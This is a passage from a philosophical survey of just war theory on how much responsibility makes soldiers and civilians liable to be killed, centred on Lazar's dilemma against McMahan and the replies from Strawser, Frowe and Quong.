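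Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, cautiously concluded that it was premature to apply Marshall's figures beyond the soldiers he had studied. Engen (2012), in *Killing for their Country*, went further, writing that Marshall's claim can be disproven and that biology and psychology give little support to an innate resistance to killing. He also described Marshall's claim as the bulwark of Grossman's historical evidence, so Grossman can hardly serve as independent support for it.

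Lazar's argument is stronger without the figure. It can still rely on support staff and soldiers away from the fighting, whose existence nobody disputes.

### Whether causal contributions have sizes

Lazar describes these soldiers' contributions as small, but he admits that it is unclear how to measure a causal contribution or how its size affects responsibility. Some philosophers doubt that size matters, and some doubt that one causal contribution can be larger than another.

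Frowe (2018), in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*, notes that McMahan and Fabre both require a contribution to pass some threshold of significance before it can make a person liable. Frowe herself thinks it matters whether a person contributes, but not how much.

Victor Tadros also denies that the degree of a contribution affects liability, though he thinks causation itself matters. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, he imagines two women who each write to a hit man telling him to kill the same victim. One letter arrives and the other gets lost in the post. The women are equally culpable, but only one has caused the threat. Tadros uses the case to argue that causation and culpability each affect liability independently.

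Sartorio goes further in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, arguing that it makes no sense to ask which of two things is more of a cause. Her example is a dish made mostly of black beans, with a little cilantro. Other beans would have worked as well, but nothing could replace the cilantro. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Both are plausible measures of contribution, and Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between them when they conflict. She concludes that theorists who want to distinguish soldiers from civilians must find a basis other than how much each contributes causally.

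Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, defend degrees of contribution. They agree that causing is all or nothing, but argue that several causes can contribute unequally to a result they bring about together. Suppose a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm jointly cause a crash. Given the background circumstances, the contribution of the drunkenness is

P(crash | drunkenness) / [P(crash | drunkenness) + P(crash | rainstorm)],

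where P(crash | drunkenness) is the probability of a crash given that the driver is drunk. If that probability is 0.9 and the corresponding probability for the rainstorm is 0.2, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rainstorm about 0.18. Beebee and Kaiserman answer Sartorio that two measures can both be meaningful. When they conflict, there may simply be no answer to the question of who is more responsible.

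On Beebee and Kaiserman's measure, the size of a contribution depends heavily on circumstances outside the act. Tightening a screw on a tank engine usually contributes very little, because plenty of people could do it and others check the work. But the contribution may be very large if the tank could not fight without that screw, only one specialist could tighten it, and he noticed by chance that it was loose. Beebee and Kaiserman sympathise with the worry that nobody could calculate the size of contributions in a real war.

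If Frowe, Tadros or Sartorio is right, a small contribution does not exempt a soldier from liability, and the first half of Lazar's dilemma must rest on soldiers' excuses. That would not help McMahan, who needs differences in the size of people's contributions to protect civilians. If Beebee and Kaiserman are right, some unjust combatants contribute much less than others, but we cannot reliably identify them by their jobs or uniforms.

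### Ignorance, duress and partiality

An unjust combatant has an excuse from ignorance if he wrongly believes that his cause is just and is not to blame for believing it. Lazar thinks McMahan sets the standard of evidence for this excuse too high, partly because the moral questions are so hard. He doubts that we can expect the average nineteen-year-old soldier to settle questions such as when an attack is too trivial to justify a war in response, or how widespread human rights abuses must be before other states may intervene.

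The facts can be just as hard to establish. Lazar says that leaders could violate at least five of the standard conditions for a just war without outsiders knowing. They could secretly provoke the enemy into attacking, adopt a disproportionate strategy, ignore peaceful alternatives, fight for resources while professing a nobler aim, or know from classified intelligence that they are unlikely to win. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since governments must protect their intelligence sources. But soldiers also face propaganda from a source they are used to trusting. Even in a democracy the truth can come out slowly. Lazar notes that British citizens waited almost seven years for a full public inquiry into the decision to go to war in Iraq. Since democracies usually fight authoritarian states, the relevant question is often how honest the authoritarian government is with its own troops.

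Some of the facts are unknowable. When a war grows out of old enmities and escalating skirmishes, there may be no answer to who started it. Whether the harm will be proportionate depends on events that have not happened yet.

Lazar's most awkward point for McMahan relies on McMahan's own claim that most people accept the moral equality of combatants. Soldiers taught in training that they do no wrong by fighting within the rules have little reason to investigate whether their war is just. They would meet the opposing view only in philosophy departments, so it seems harsh to call them negligent.

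Duress excuses other soldiers. McMahan points out that liberal democracies do not severely punish people for refusing to fight in a particular war. Lazar answers that the opponents of these democracies often do, and that Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf Wars.

Lazar also thinks that reasonable partiality lowers the standard of evidence a soldier must meet before fighting. Soldiers on an unjust side may still see their families and neighbours in danger. He gives the example of Georgia in 2008. On the evidence he cites, Georgia had provoked Russia and was fighting unjustly, but the Russian response killed many Georgian soldiers and civilians. Lazar argues that a soldier who is genuinely unsure whether his cause is just deserves some allowance for taking the risk of fighting, because wrongly refusing to fight could lead to the deaths of people he loves. This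 allowance does not extend to a soldier who knows that his cause is unjust, and Lazar does not claim that a man may kill innocent strangers to save his family.

Lazar agrees that people on the unjust side sometimes protect their families best by opposing the war, but the soldiers he has in mind do not know that they are on the unjust side. If the enemy is also fighting unjustly, working for their own country's defeat may be a bad idea anyway.

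In his 2011 reply, McMahan says that soldiers who know they may kill people must make a strenuous effort to find out whether the killing would be justified. He thinks most soldiers in an unjust war cannot plausibly claim that they had no way of learning that they ought not to fight. He adds that even a full excuse would leave them liable. That is consistent with his theory, but, as Lazar says, it requires a low threshold of responsibility for liability. How many soldiers have good excuses is partly an empirical question, and neither philosopher offers much more than examples.

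### Whether fighting is riskier than refusing

McMahan holds soldiers to a high standard of evidence because he thinks fighting is morally riskier than refusing to fight. Lazar answers three arguments for this view.

The first argument concerns the two mistakes a soldier could make. If he fights in an unjust war, he may intentionally kill people who are not liable and help an unjust cause succeed. If he refuses to fight in a just war, he only allows innocent people to die and fails to help a just cause. Most people think it is worse to kill someone intentionally than to let someone die.

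Lazar replies that a soldier who mistakenly thinks his cause is just does not intend to promote an unjust one. He adds that fighting involves omissions and refusing to fight involves actions, so the distinction between acting and omitting does not clearly favour refusal. And if a person has a specific duty to protect someone, failing to protect them can be almost as bad as killing. Soldiers have such duties through their contracts and their role, and Lazar believes that people generally owe special protection to their families and compatriots.

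The reply about intentions is incomplete. The mistaken soldier does not intend to promote injustice, but he does intend to kill the people he shoots, whereas a man who wrongly stays at home intends nobody's death. Lazar therefore has to rely on duties of protection to offset this difference, and they probably offset only part of it.

McMahan's second argument is that the drawbacks of not fighting a just war are prudential rather than moral, meaning they affect the person's interests rather than the rightness of his conduct. Lazar disagrees, because letting an invader overrun a valuable political community, or letting a genocide continue, is a grave moral failure. He adds that some unjust wars are less serious than others. An army can fight for limited aims, withdraw if its cause proves mistaken, and help rebuild the country it wrongly attacked, though none of this helps the people it has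 already killed.

The third argument, that refusing to fight carries little risk, depends on just causes always attracting enough volunteers, but they have not always done so. Lazar notes that even the Second World War required conscription, and that nobody intervened in time in Rwanda. He argues that if everyone followed McMahan's advice, states would fight only the wars that were obviously just. Interventions like those in Kosovo and Sierra Leone might never have happened unless enough soldiers had ignored his advice.

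A defender could say that if all soldiers were so cautious, there would be no aggression to resist. Lazar answers that conscientious people can still misunderstand each other. In any case, a theory of just war has to work in a world where many people do not follow it, since otherwise we could simply be pacifists.

Lazar needs to show only that uncertainty excuses a significant number of unjust combatants, and his replies make that plausible. He does not need to show that fighting and refusing are equally risky.

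### Why just combatants cannot tell who is liable

If the threshold is high and some unjust combatants fall below it, the other side must find out which ones. According to Lazar, a just combatant would have to know at least each enemy's personal history, the context in which he decided to fight, his connection to a particular threat, his capacity for responsible agency, and his beliefs and intentions. The just combatant would also have to know that his own cause was just. Raising the threshold makes this harder, because there are more people to spare and identifying each of them takes more information.

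Without this information, just combatants will intentionally kill many people who are not liable, and the result is contingent pacifism.

McMahan and Tadros suggested to Lazar that these deaths might count as unintended, because a just combatant intends to kill only those who are liable and the others die as a side effect. Lazar replies that someone who aims at a man's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill that man, whether or not the man turns out to be liable. The proposal would also make a killing easier to justify because the killer made a mistake, although McMahan argues elsewhere that mistakes of fact excuse people rather than justify what they do.

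McMahan developed the proposal in 2011 with a series of cases. A pilot in a just war sees about 99 unjust combatants and one civilian in an open area, and has only a large bomb. Most people agree that he can drop it without intending to kill the civilian. Now suppose the soldiers put a uniform on the civilian, so the pilot cannot tell which person he is. McMahan thinks this does not change the pilot's intention. Finally, suppose a helicopter crew has a gun instead of a bomb and shoots all 100 people one by one, knowing that one of them is innocent. McMahan concludes that the crew does not violate the constraint against intentionally killing the innocent.

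McMahan concedes that the crew member intends to kill the civilian he shoots, but thinks he is reasonably mistaken about who that person is. In McMahan's view, a terrorist who kills a child, believing that the child's nationality makes it liable, is different because he is unreasonably mistaken about who has moral protection.

McMahan says that his conclusions apply to ordinary soldiers too, but the comparison is imperfect because their mistake is of a different kind from the helicopter crew's. A just combatant who shoots an excused enemy is right that the man is a soldier, but doesn't know the man's reasons for fighting or how much choice he had.

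McMahan's argument also assumes that most unjust combatants are liable. He imagines a war in which roughly 95 percent are, and in which the just combatants reasonably believe this. At that rate, an army that killed 10,000 enemy soldiers at random would kill about 500 people who were not liable. Those deaths might be proportionate if the cause were important enough. But the 95 percent figure is only supposed, and if liability requires a high degree of responsibility and Lazar is right about excuses, the real proportion of liable combatants would be considerably lower.

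### Lazar's paradox and the knife attacker

Lazar derives a paradox from the same lack of information.

1. It is impossible to discriminate between liable and nonliable combatants, because war provides too little information.
2. Many combatants are not liable, because they are not responsible enough for the threats they pose.
3. Anyone who chooses to kill while knowing both these things chooses to kill indiscriminately.
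4. Anyone who chooses to kill indiscriminately is fully responsible for the threats he poses, and so is liable.
5. It is therefore easy to discriminate between liable and nonliable combatants.

The conclusion contradicts the first step, and the fourth step contradicts the second. Lazar leaves the puzzle unsolved. As he states it, it applies only to soldiers who know the first two steps, and few soldiers have considered either. So most of the soldiers he describes as excused would not become liable through this argument.

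In *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, published in 2011 alongside McMahan's reply, Strawser argues that telling who is liable is difficult, and that Lazar wrongly treats it as impossible. If soldiers can sometimes tell, the first step is false, and a soldier who kills in war is not necessarily killing indiscriminately.

Strawser supports this with an example from outside war. A stranger charges at you in the street with a large knife. You don't know his history, beliefs or motives, and he might have an excuse. But you know that you haven't provoked him, he doesn't seem to be saving anyone by killing you, and he shows no sign of being under someone else's control. Most people think this is enough evidence to justify defending yourself, with lethal force if necessary.

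A soldier needs similar evidence, and he also needs good reason to believe that his cause is just. Strawser thinks soldiers can have it. A Polish soldier facing the German invasion in 1939 had plenty of evidence that his country was in the right, as did a Kuwaiti defending against Iraq in 1990. Strawser grants that there is usually more uncertainty in war, but he thinks the difference is only one of degree. If Lazar's standard of knowledge ruled out killing in war, it would also rule out much ordinary self-defence. Lazar could avoid this by basing self-defence on something other than the attacker's liability, but Strawser considers that a serious drawback.

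The comparison shows that just combatants don't need the complete biography Lazar asks for, but not that they have enough evidence if the threshold for liability is high. The victim in the street has no particular reason to think the attacker is excused, whereas a soldier fighting an army of deceived conscripts has excellent reason to think that many of his targets are. One person defending himself may also well make no mistake, but an army that makes the same judgment thousands of times will almost certainly kill people who are not liable.

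Strawser also suggests replacing McMahan's fact-relative standard with an evidence-relative one, so that nobody becomes liable by doing something that was permissible given his evidence. Combatants on the just side who kill a nonliable enemy by reasonable mistake therefore do not become liable themselves. Their side can also investigate what the enemy's soldiers have been able to learn about the war and restrict its attacks to match, perhaps using Strawser's graded categories of combatant. It is easier to find out what a government has told its army than what each soldier has done and believed.

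Strawser's standard makes the question more manageable, but it could increase the number of people whom just combatants must spare. If an unjust combatant has good evidence that his cause is just, his fighting may be permissible on that evidence, and then he is not liable. The better his government's propaganda, the fewer of its soldiers the other side may kill on grounds of liability. The standard protects a just combatant who makes a reasonable mistake, but the person he kills still had a right to life.

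The knife attack is also a poor model for artillery and bombing. The man in the street sees his attacker, whereas a gunner shelling a position several kilometres away sees nobody and has evidence only about the enemy force as a whole. He may know that it has invaded his country, but he knows nothing about any particular reservist asleep there.

Strawser answers that long-range artillery and unguided "dumb bombs" are becoming outdated, and that newer weapons such as drones allow more discriminate attacks. His prediction about artillery has been wrong so far, since both sides in the war in Ukraine have relied on it heavily. Better weapons would also solve only part of the problem. A drone operator who watches a man for several hours may learn whether he is a cook or a gunner, and so something about his contribution, but will rarely learn whether his government forced him to serve or convinced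 him with lies.

Strawser accepts that an army could not win some wars within these limits, and he says that going to war would then be unjust. For a war that an army could win only with heavy shelling, his view comes close to contingent pacifism, unless evidence about a whole force is enough to justify killing each person in it.

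## Why a threshold that reaches those soldiers also reaches civilians

McMahan can avoid contingent pacifism by setting the liability threshold so low that even a ship's cook or a deceived conscript is above it. The second half of Lazar's 2010 argument is about the civilians who would then be above it too.

### What civilians contribute

Lazar lists many ways civilians contribute to a war. They pay the taxes that fund it, vote for the government that wages it and make the army's supplies. Their public support gives the war legitimacy, which attracts more support. Parents bring up the soldiers and may encourage them to fight. Less directly, citizens spend years building the wealth and institutions that make their state strong enough to fight, and a maths teacher may give a pupil the skills he later needs as a gunner. Lazar also includes children, whose parents may fight for their sake, and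 notes that McMahan thinks a child can be a morally responsible agent by the age of eight.

Each taxpayer's or voter's contribution is small, and the war would go on without it. Lazar argues that the same is true of many soldiers, such as the aircraft carrier's cooks, and that if these soldiers contribute enough to be liable, so do taxpayers and voters.

Some of the examples are stronger than others. McMahan can treat the teacher and the parents as he treats the woman who gives birth to a future murderer, and say that their acts have the wrong sort of causal link to the killing, though he still has to explain what the right sort is. He can't say this about someone who makes artillery shells. She contributes at least as much as the cook does, and the use of the shells was foreseeable.

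Excuses do not clearly separate soldiers from civilians either, since governments deceive both. In *The Morality and Law of War*, Lazar adds that many civilians cannot claim duress or reasonable ignorance and are therefore culpable.

According to Frowe, Lazar's Overlap Hypothesis is that, wherever the threshold lies, a significant proportion of civilians are as responsible for the war's unjustified threats as a significant proportion of soldiers. This can be true even if the average soldier is more responsible than the average civilian.

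### Fitting the harm to the person's responsibility

McMahan accepts that most civilians on the unjust side share some responsibility for the war. According to Lazar, McMahan still argues in *Killing in War* that the vast majority are not liable to intentional attack, because killing them would be disproportionate to their slight responsibility and would do little to stop the war.

The appeal to proportionality works as it does in Lazar's vase theft case. Besides the bottle, the tackle and the kick, the owner could grab the vase first, foreseeably knocking over a bottle that will land on the man's head as hard as if she had hit him with it. McMahan thinks intentional harm is more serious than unintended harm, so if the man is only agent-responsible, the owner may have to grab the vase instead of striking him.

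The owner can adjust what she does because she has several ways of saving the vase, but people at war often lack such options. Lazar argues that if either an innocent person or a slightly responsible civilian must die, McMahan's reasoning about the careful driver applies, and even a slight difference in responsibility decides who should die. The civilian, unlike the innocent person, took a small risk that has turned into an unjustified threat. Narrow proportionality did not rule out killing the driver, so it is hard to see how it could rule out killing the civilian.

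McMahan could instead protect civilians by making soldiers accept more danger for their sake. He says, for example, that allied troops in the 1991 Gulf War should have taken greater risks, such as trying to take prisoners, when they faced Iraqi conscripts than when they faced the Republican Guard, whose members he considers more responsible. This resembles tackling the thief and accepting the bruises. Lazar replies that the risks soldiers take in war are risks of death. If ten soldiers each accept a 30 percent chance of dying, about three will die. The army has then let three people with no responsibility die to spare enemy civilians with a little, which is the reverse of what McMahan's principle requires. It has not shared a harm between the two groups. And if low responsibility did entitle civilians to this protection, it would entitle many soldiers to it as well.

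### The prison guards and the labyrinth

Perhaps killing a great many slightly responsible people is disproportionate even when killing one would not be. McMahan supports this with a prison case, which Frowe describes in *Jeff McMahan, Killing In War*, a review of his book. In McMahan's case, the enemy has unjustly imprisoned ten civilians, and reluctant conscripts are guarding them. If rescuers would have to kill five hundred guards to free the prisoners, McMahan thinks the rescue would be disproportionate. He explains that killing any one of the five hundred does too little to free the prisoners to justify the harm to that guard. So none of the guards is liable, although a guard on his own might have been.

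Lazar answers with a hypothetical case in which a prisoner is held in a labyrinth with only one guard. Killing the guard gets a rescuer inside, but most of the work of freeing the prisoner remains. Since the rescuer cannot save the prisoner any other way, it seems irrelevant to the guard's liability that the killing is only a small part of the rescue. Lazar also points out that if liability fell as the number of guards rose, wrongdoers could escape it by recruiting a large enough gang.

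Frowe makes a similar point about ten people trying to murder one person. Killing a single member of the gang achieves little, because the other nine will still kill the victim. Yet that member is surely liable, and she argues that if killing all ten is proportionate, killing each of them must be too. She concludes that all five hundred guards are liable, and that if killing them is wrong, it must be for some reason other than a lack of liability.

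The labyrinth and gang cases undermine McMahan's explanation but not necessarily his verdict. One person dies in the labyrinth rescue and five hundred die in the prison rescue, and many people will think this difference matters. In 2011 McMahan offered a better explanation of why it does. He imagines a thousand people queuing outside his door, each of whom will kill him unless he kills them first. If they are all culpable, he may kill them all. If they are all minimally responsible, he thinks killing them all would be disproportionate, though he could permissibly kill any one of them alone. Each person in the queue poses a complete threat, so the size of their contributions cannot explain the difference.

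McMahan's explanation starts from harms that two people could share. Suppose a minimally responsible person will paralyse you unless you paralyse him. If you could leave him the use of his arms by giving up one of your fingers, you should. If you can't, you may paralyse him completely, but you have some reason to compensate him afterwards, because sharing the harm would have been fairer. McMahan calls this a moral "remainder". Harming a culpable attacker leaves no remainder, but the remainders from harming minimally responsible people add up, and with enough such people they may outweigh the defender's claim to priority.

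This gives civilians some protection against massive attacks, but it protects excused conscripts equally. Killing fifty thousand invading soldiers who had good excuses would leave fifty thousand remainders, so the country they invaded might have to stop defending itself. McMahan can avoid that result only if most soldiers are considerably more responsible than most civilians, and Lazar disputes that they are.

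### The charge of a double standard

Lazar accuses McMahan of reaching different verdicts about soldiers and civilians by applying different standards. For soldiers, McMahan rejects nearly all excuses, dismisses the objection that many of them contribute little, and treats agent-responsibility as enough for liability. For civilians, he examines excuses far less strictly, denies that they are causally implicated, and requires a high degree of responsibility. He also counts the importance of victory as a reason for killing minimally responsible soldiers, but does not mention it in the case of civilians.

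In one of McMahan's examples, a country is secretly planning an unjust attack on its neighbour, which can save itself only by striking first. McMahan allows the neighbour's forces to kill soldiers who are blamelessly ignorant of the plan and have so far done nothing wrong. Lazar thinks that if those soldiers are liable, there is no reason to be lenient with civilians who have contributed to a war and are often partly to blame for it.

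Lazar expects that, judged by a single standard, both soldiers and civilians will range from blameless to fully culpable, and their contributions from tiny to decisive. He argues that anyone who finds the results of a low threshold implausible should reject the reasoning that supports it, rather than add a proportionality rule that conflicts with that reasoning.

### The attack that kills 90,000 people

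McMahan's appeal to effectiveness does not depend on how responsible civilians are. He thinks killing them generally does nothing to achieve a just cause, and that nobody can be liable to be killed when killing them would achieve nothing.

Lazar looks for the most favourable version of this condition. If an attack only had to contribute to victory, many attacks on civilians would qualify, because enough destruction in a country's economic and political centres could leave it unable to fight. He mentions the blockade of Germany in the First World War as effective in one respect. If victory had to be impossible without the attack, hardly any tactic would qualify, because there is often more than one way to win. A more sensible rule would require an army to choose the way of winning that causes the least suffering. But McMahan says that harms to liable people do not count as bad effects when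 we judge proportionality, so on his view the army must choose the way that causes the least suffering to people who are *not* liable.

Lazar uses an example to show what this implies. Country A launches an aggressive war against country B. B's leaders predict that they can win a conventional war but will lose 20,000 of their own soldiers and civilians. They can instead win without any deaths on B's side by launching massive attacks on A's economic, political and social institutions. These attacks will kill 90,000 of A's civilians, of whom 72,000 are adults and 18,000 are children, who are not liable.

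Nobody on B's side is liable, so all 20,000 of their deaths count. If the threshold is low, the 72,000 adults are presumably liable, and their deaths do not count. That leaves the 18,000 children, whose deaths B foresees but does not intend. Since 18,000 is less than 20,000, B should attack A's civilians. The answer would be the same if the attacks killed 720,000 adults and 18,000 children.

McMahan could object that 18,000 deaths are too close to 20,000. He writes in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that killing an innocent bystander is justified as the lesser evil only if the harm is "substantially less" than the harm it prevents. B would also be killing the children itself, whereas A would be doing the killing in the conventional war. But Lazar could change the example so that B would lose 200,000 lives in the conventional war. The attacks would then probably meet the stricter test, and the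 adults' deaths would still not count.

The presence of children does not reliably protect civilians either, because an army could attack places with few children. According to the list Lazar cites, the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,819 people, of whom only eight were children.

Lazar also doubts that attacks on civilians are as ineffective as McMahan supposes. He cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who examined thirteen suicide terrorist campaigns that ended between 1980 and 2003 and found that seven led the target state to make significant policy changes toward the terrorists' main goals. McMahan replies that terrorism is generally less effective than defence because it works only if other people decide to give in. Thirteen campaigns is also a small sample, and a state may change its policy for reasons unrelated to the attacks. But Lazar needs to show only that such attacks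 sometimes work, since the protection McMahan's argument gives civilians lapses whenever they do.

The implications for unintended killing are more troubling, because they do not depend on whether terrorism works. Anyone who is liable to be killed intentionally is also liable to be killed as a side effect. If most of the adults near a military target are liable, an army need not spare them. Lazar infers that the army could bomb from high altitude instead of sending ground troops, and drop unguided bombs instead of laser-guided ones that soldiers must risk their lives to aim.

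Lazar treats these results as a refutation of the low threshold. He uses a common method in political philosophy, testing theories against our considered moral judgments and revising whichever seems less secure. Few judgments about war are more secure than the judgment that massacring civilians is wrong, and McMahan shares it. *Killing in War* ends with an extract from a letter in which Osama bin Laden justified the September 11 attacks by saying that Americans vote for their government and pay for its weapons. McMahan replies that bin Laden had no just cause, that the victims were not responsible enough, and that the attacks were not effective. Lazar thinks that in this reply McMahan accepts bin Laden's main premises and disputes only how he applied them. Lazar considers such attacks outrageous in almost any context, and sudden death "a profoundly disproportionate response to innocent inadvertence".

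### McMahan's 2011 reply

McMahan answered that the same factors determine anyone's liability, whether soldier or civilian: the size and probability of the wrongful harm, how much the person contributes to it, how foreseeable it is, whether they contribute intentionally, recklessly or negligently, what excuses they have, whether others are more responsible, and how much harming them would reduce the danger. He argued that these factors usually count heavily against soldiers and only slightly against civilians.

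McMahan considers each way civilians contribute to war. People vote for many reasons, often when no war is in prospect, and a single vote almost never changes the result. Usually only a small part of a person's taxes goes to war, the state compels payment, and taxes also fund many worthy aims, so paying them is morally justified. McMahan thinks justified conduct cannot make anyone liable, so paying taxes cannot. Productive work is usually justified too, and if strengthening the economy made people liable, foreign trading partners would also be liable. Failing to protest makes no causal contribution, and protesting against everything one's state does wrong would be "more than a full-time job".

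Civilians also know that they have almost no effect on the war, so they have much less reason than soldiers to find out whether it is just. McMahan compares the risk most civilians impose on him to that from ordinary drivers, and the risk most soldiers impose to that from a driver who intends to run McMahan over if he finds him.

The argument about justification is the best of these, because McMahan can apply it equally to soldiers. Paying taxes can be permissible even when the state spends some of the money on an unjust war, but on his view fighting in that war is impermissible. This is a little hard to reconcile with his treatment of the ambulance driver, whose good reason for driving does not exempt her from liability when she is about to hit a pedestrian. He could say that her trip would be impermissible if she knew how it would end, while a taxpayer who knew all the facts would still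 have good reason to pay, since withholding the money would not stop the war. But the argument does not cover civilians who make shells or campaign for the invasion.

The rest of the reply shows mainly that most civilians are less responsible than most soldiers, which is compatible with the overlap Lazar describes. McMahan thinks this general difference still matters because liable civilians live among many more people who are not liable, so attacking them would kill too many innocent people, whereas most members of an unjust army are liable. This assumes that few civilians are above the threshold, but a threshold low enough to include the carrier's cooks may include many more of them. Lazar had already answered a similar argument in 2010. He thinks frontline soldiers are at least as likely to be morally innocent as the average adult civilian, and that an army does not respect the rights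 of the innocent people it attacks just because another course would have wronged more people.

McMahan concedes to Lazar that, in principle, a minimally responsible civilian could be liable to be killed if an innocent person's life depended on it. But he thinks it matters how the killing would save that life. Suppose a civilian is about to make a small contribution that, together with many others, is just enough to cause someone's death. Killing her would be defensive because it would remove part of the threat, and McMahan does not find it counterintuitive that she is liable. Attacks on civilians almost never work this way, but instead by frightening other people into giving up. McMahan calls this opportunistic killing, and suggests that a person may have to be significantly culpable to be liable to it.

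This distinction applies the same standard to soldiers and civilians, since killing a captured soldier to terrify his comrades would also be opportunistic. It also explains well what is wrong with terror bombing, but it covers only one kind of attack. Bombing a munitions factory during a shift removes part of the enemy's capacity to fight, and some of the attacks in Lazar's example could do the same. The distinction also doesn't protect civilians who die as a side effect of an attack on something else. If they are liable, an army may still discount most of the harm to them, apart from any remainders their deaths leave.

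### Strawser's graded categories

Strawser defends McMahan by considering what civilians and their attackers can know. Most civilians contribute to a war only indirectly and negligibly, and they can foresee that their contribution will be negligible. Most are therefore not liable on the evidence-relative standard Strawser prefers. He thinks they are not liable even on McMahan's fact-relative standard, because people who can foresee that their contribution is negligible are essentially not responsible for the result.

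Strawser adds that just combatants would rarely know enough to attack civilians permissibly. They would need good evidence that the attack would thwart the unjust cause and that no milder measure, such as capture, would work as well. He considers this uncertainty different in kind from uncertainty about soldiers, whose contributions are usually direct and easy to see. He accepts that a few civilians, such as high-level decision makers, may be legitimate targets, and does not find this implausible.

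The argument from negligible effects is risky for McMahan. A careful driver can also foresee that the danger from any one trip is negligible. If that removes responsibility, the driver is not liable, and McMahan loses the case that best supports his low threshold. Strawser could answer that the driver takes a tiny chance of causing a whole death, while the taxpayer makes a tiny contribution to many deaths. But a cook on an aircraft carrier, much like the taxpayer, can foresee that his work will make no difference to the war, so he should escape liability too.

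Strawser's proposal for new categories of enemy partly accepts this. An army would replace the two categories of combatant and noncombatant with several grades of each, such as first-, second- and third-degree combatants. The grades would depend on what he calls reasonable perceived liability, the army's best estimate of people's liability after making every reasonable effort to assess it. Each grade would have its own rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how troops may use force.

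Strawser argues that the usual categories of combatant and civilian fit some people badly. A military lawyer who spends the war trying to limit her own side's crimes counts as a combatant, while a civilian who analyses targets in a command centre may not. Walzer and the philosopher Thomas Nagel both thought that a just army could kill munitions workers at work but not at home, which suggests that they also needed more than two categories. Strawser also sees a partial precedent in Afghanistan, where NATO forces were attacking al-Qaeda more aggressively than the Taliban when he wrote in 2011, though only for practical reasons.

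Grading avoids the double standard because the army measures everyone on the same scale. Some soldiers would gain protection and some civilians would lose it. Strawser admits that the scheme would demand nearly "Herculean-like self-control" from troops. Units would also mix soldiers of different grades, so he has to justify some of the excess harm to the less liable ones as unintended. More importantly, an army would still have to choose the lowest grade it may kill. A low cutoff would permit it to kill many civilians and a high one would require it to spare many soldiers, so Lazar's dilemma returns.

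### Accepting that civilians can be liable

Frowe does not think a theory of war fails if it implies that many civilians are liable. In *Defensive Killing* (2014), she argues that civilians who intentionally contribute to an unjust war forfeit their rights against harm and are liable to attack by just combatants. She thinks it matters whether people contribute, not how much, so she does not need to show that munitions workers contribute less than soldiers.

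In *Understanding Defensive Killing*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Frowe says that civilians can forfeit their rights by making munitions, providing intelligence or providing medical supplies. But she expects permissible attacks on them to be "few and far between", because it would be hard to kill such civilians without harming innocent people, and killing one typical contributor would do too little good to justify that harm.

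Frowe also rejects McMahan's view that people are liable only to harm that would be useful. In her review, she imagines a murderer chasing a victim who has a parachute and could jump to safety. If the victim kills the murderer instead, she thinks, the murderer can hardly complain that the victim should have jumped. On her view, liability depends on what a person has done, and necessity is a separate limit on what others may do in response. If the same is true of civilians, a pointless attack on a liable munitions worker would be impermissible but would not wrong the worker.

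Frowe avoids the double standard most completely, since she applies one test to soldiers and civilians and accepts the results. Her emphasis on intention may also make fewer civilians liable. A maths teacher or a reluctant taxpayer does not normally intend to help the war, whereas an army cook usually means to support the soldiers he feeds. People who make weapons, or who give money because they want their side to win, would remain liable.

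The drawback is that their safety depends on who is near them. A munitions worker is safe largely because she has innocent neighbours. If she were alone, or if everyone near her had also contributed to the war, she would lose most of that protection. This is easier to accept for someone who knowingly makes shells for an army of conquest than for the voters and taxpayers in Lazar's examples.

McMahan, Frowe and several other critics of Walzer also argue that the law should go on forbidding attacks on civilians, even those who are morally liable to be killed. Soldiers on both sides believe that their cause is just, so unjust combatants would abuse any legal permission to kill liable civilians. Lazar replies that this does not answer the objection. He compares it to a utilitarian's assurance that slavery would never produce the most happiness, when the objection is that nobody's freedom should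 depend on such a calculation.

Lazar also doubts that McMahan can explain why soldiers should obey the law against killing civilians. McMahan says soldiers should obey the law when it forbids something that morality merely permits, but should follow morality when it requires something the law forbids. Soldiers have duties to protect their comrades and their country. If residents of a city are revealing soldiers' positions to the enemy, killing liable civilians might be a way to fulfil those duties. Morality could then require the killing, in which case McMahan's view implies that soldiers should break the law.

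## Other accounts of what makes a person liable

Lazar's dilemma concerns how much responsibility a person must bear to be liable to be killed. It might disappear if liability depended on something else, such as how a person treats others or whether they are to blame. Philosophers have proposed several such accounts, mostly with individual attackers in mind. Four examples help to compare them: the careful driver, a mistaken resident, a deceived soldier, and a taxpayer whose country is fighting an unjust war.

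In McMahan's example of the mistaken resident, a notorious killer has escaped from prison, and the authorities have warned people nearby that he will attack anyone he meets. The killer's identical twin, who knows nothing about the escape, has car trouble on a stormy night and knocks at the nearest house to ask to use the phone. The resident takes him for the killer and lunges at him with a knife. In the example, the resident's belief is justified, so he is no more to blame than the careful driver, though unlike her he intends to kill.

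The example of the deceived soldiers comes from Quong's *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), which sets out his own account of liability. A totalitarian regime uses subtle and persuasive lies to convince a group of young soldiers that their neighbours keep attacking them. It then orders them to shell a border village that it describes as a terrorist camp, but where only innocent civilians live. A peacekeeping force knows the truth but can save the villagers only by killing the soldiers. Quong finds it obvious that the peacekeepers should do so, even if they must kill significantly more people than they save. He concludes that the soldiers are liable even though they are blameless.

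McMahan also thinks blameless people such as the resident and the soldiers can be liable. He and Quong disagree about the driver, and therefore about what makes the others liable.

### Quong's moral status account

Quong thinks people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, quotes his full definition, which has three parts. A person is liable to defensive harm for an act when:

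1. the act is permissible in the evidence-relative sense only on the assumption that someone else lacks a certain moral right;
2. that other person does have the right; and
3. he or she therefore faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to it.

The resident meets all three conditions. Using a knife against a visitor is permissible only if the visitor has lost his right not to be attacked, and the twin has done nothing to lose it. The resident has good evidence that the twin has lost this right, but Quong thinks a mistake about another person's moral status is so serious that it is reasonable for the person who makes it to bear the consequences.

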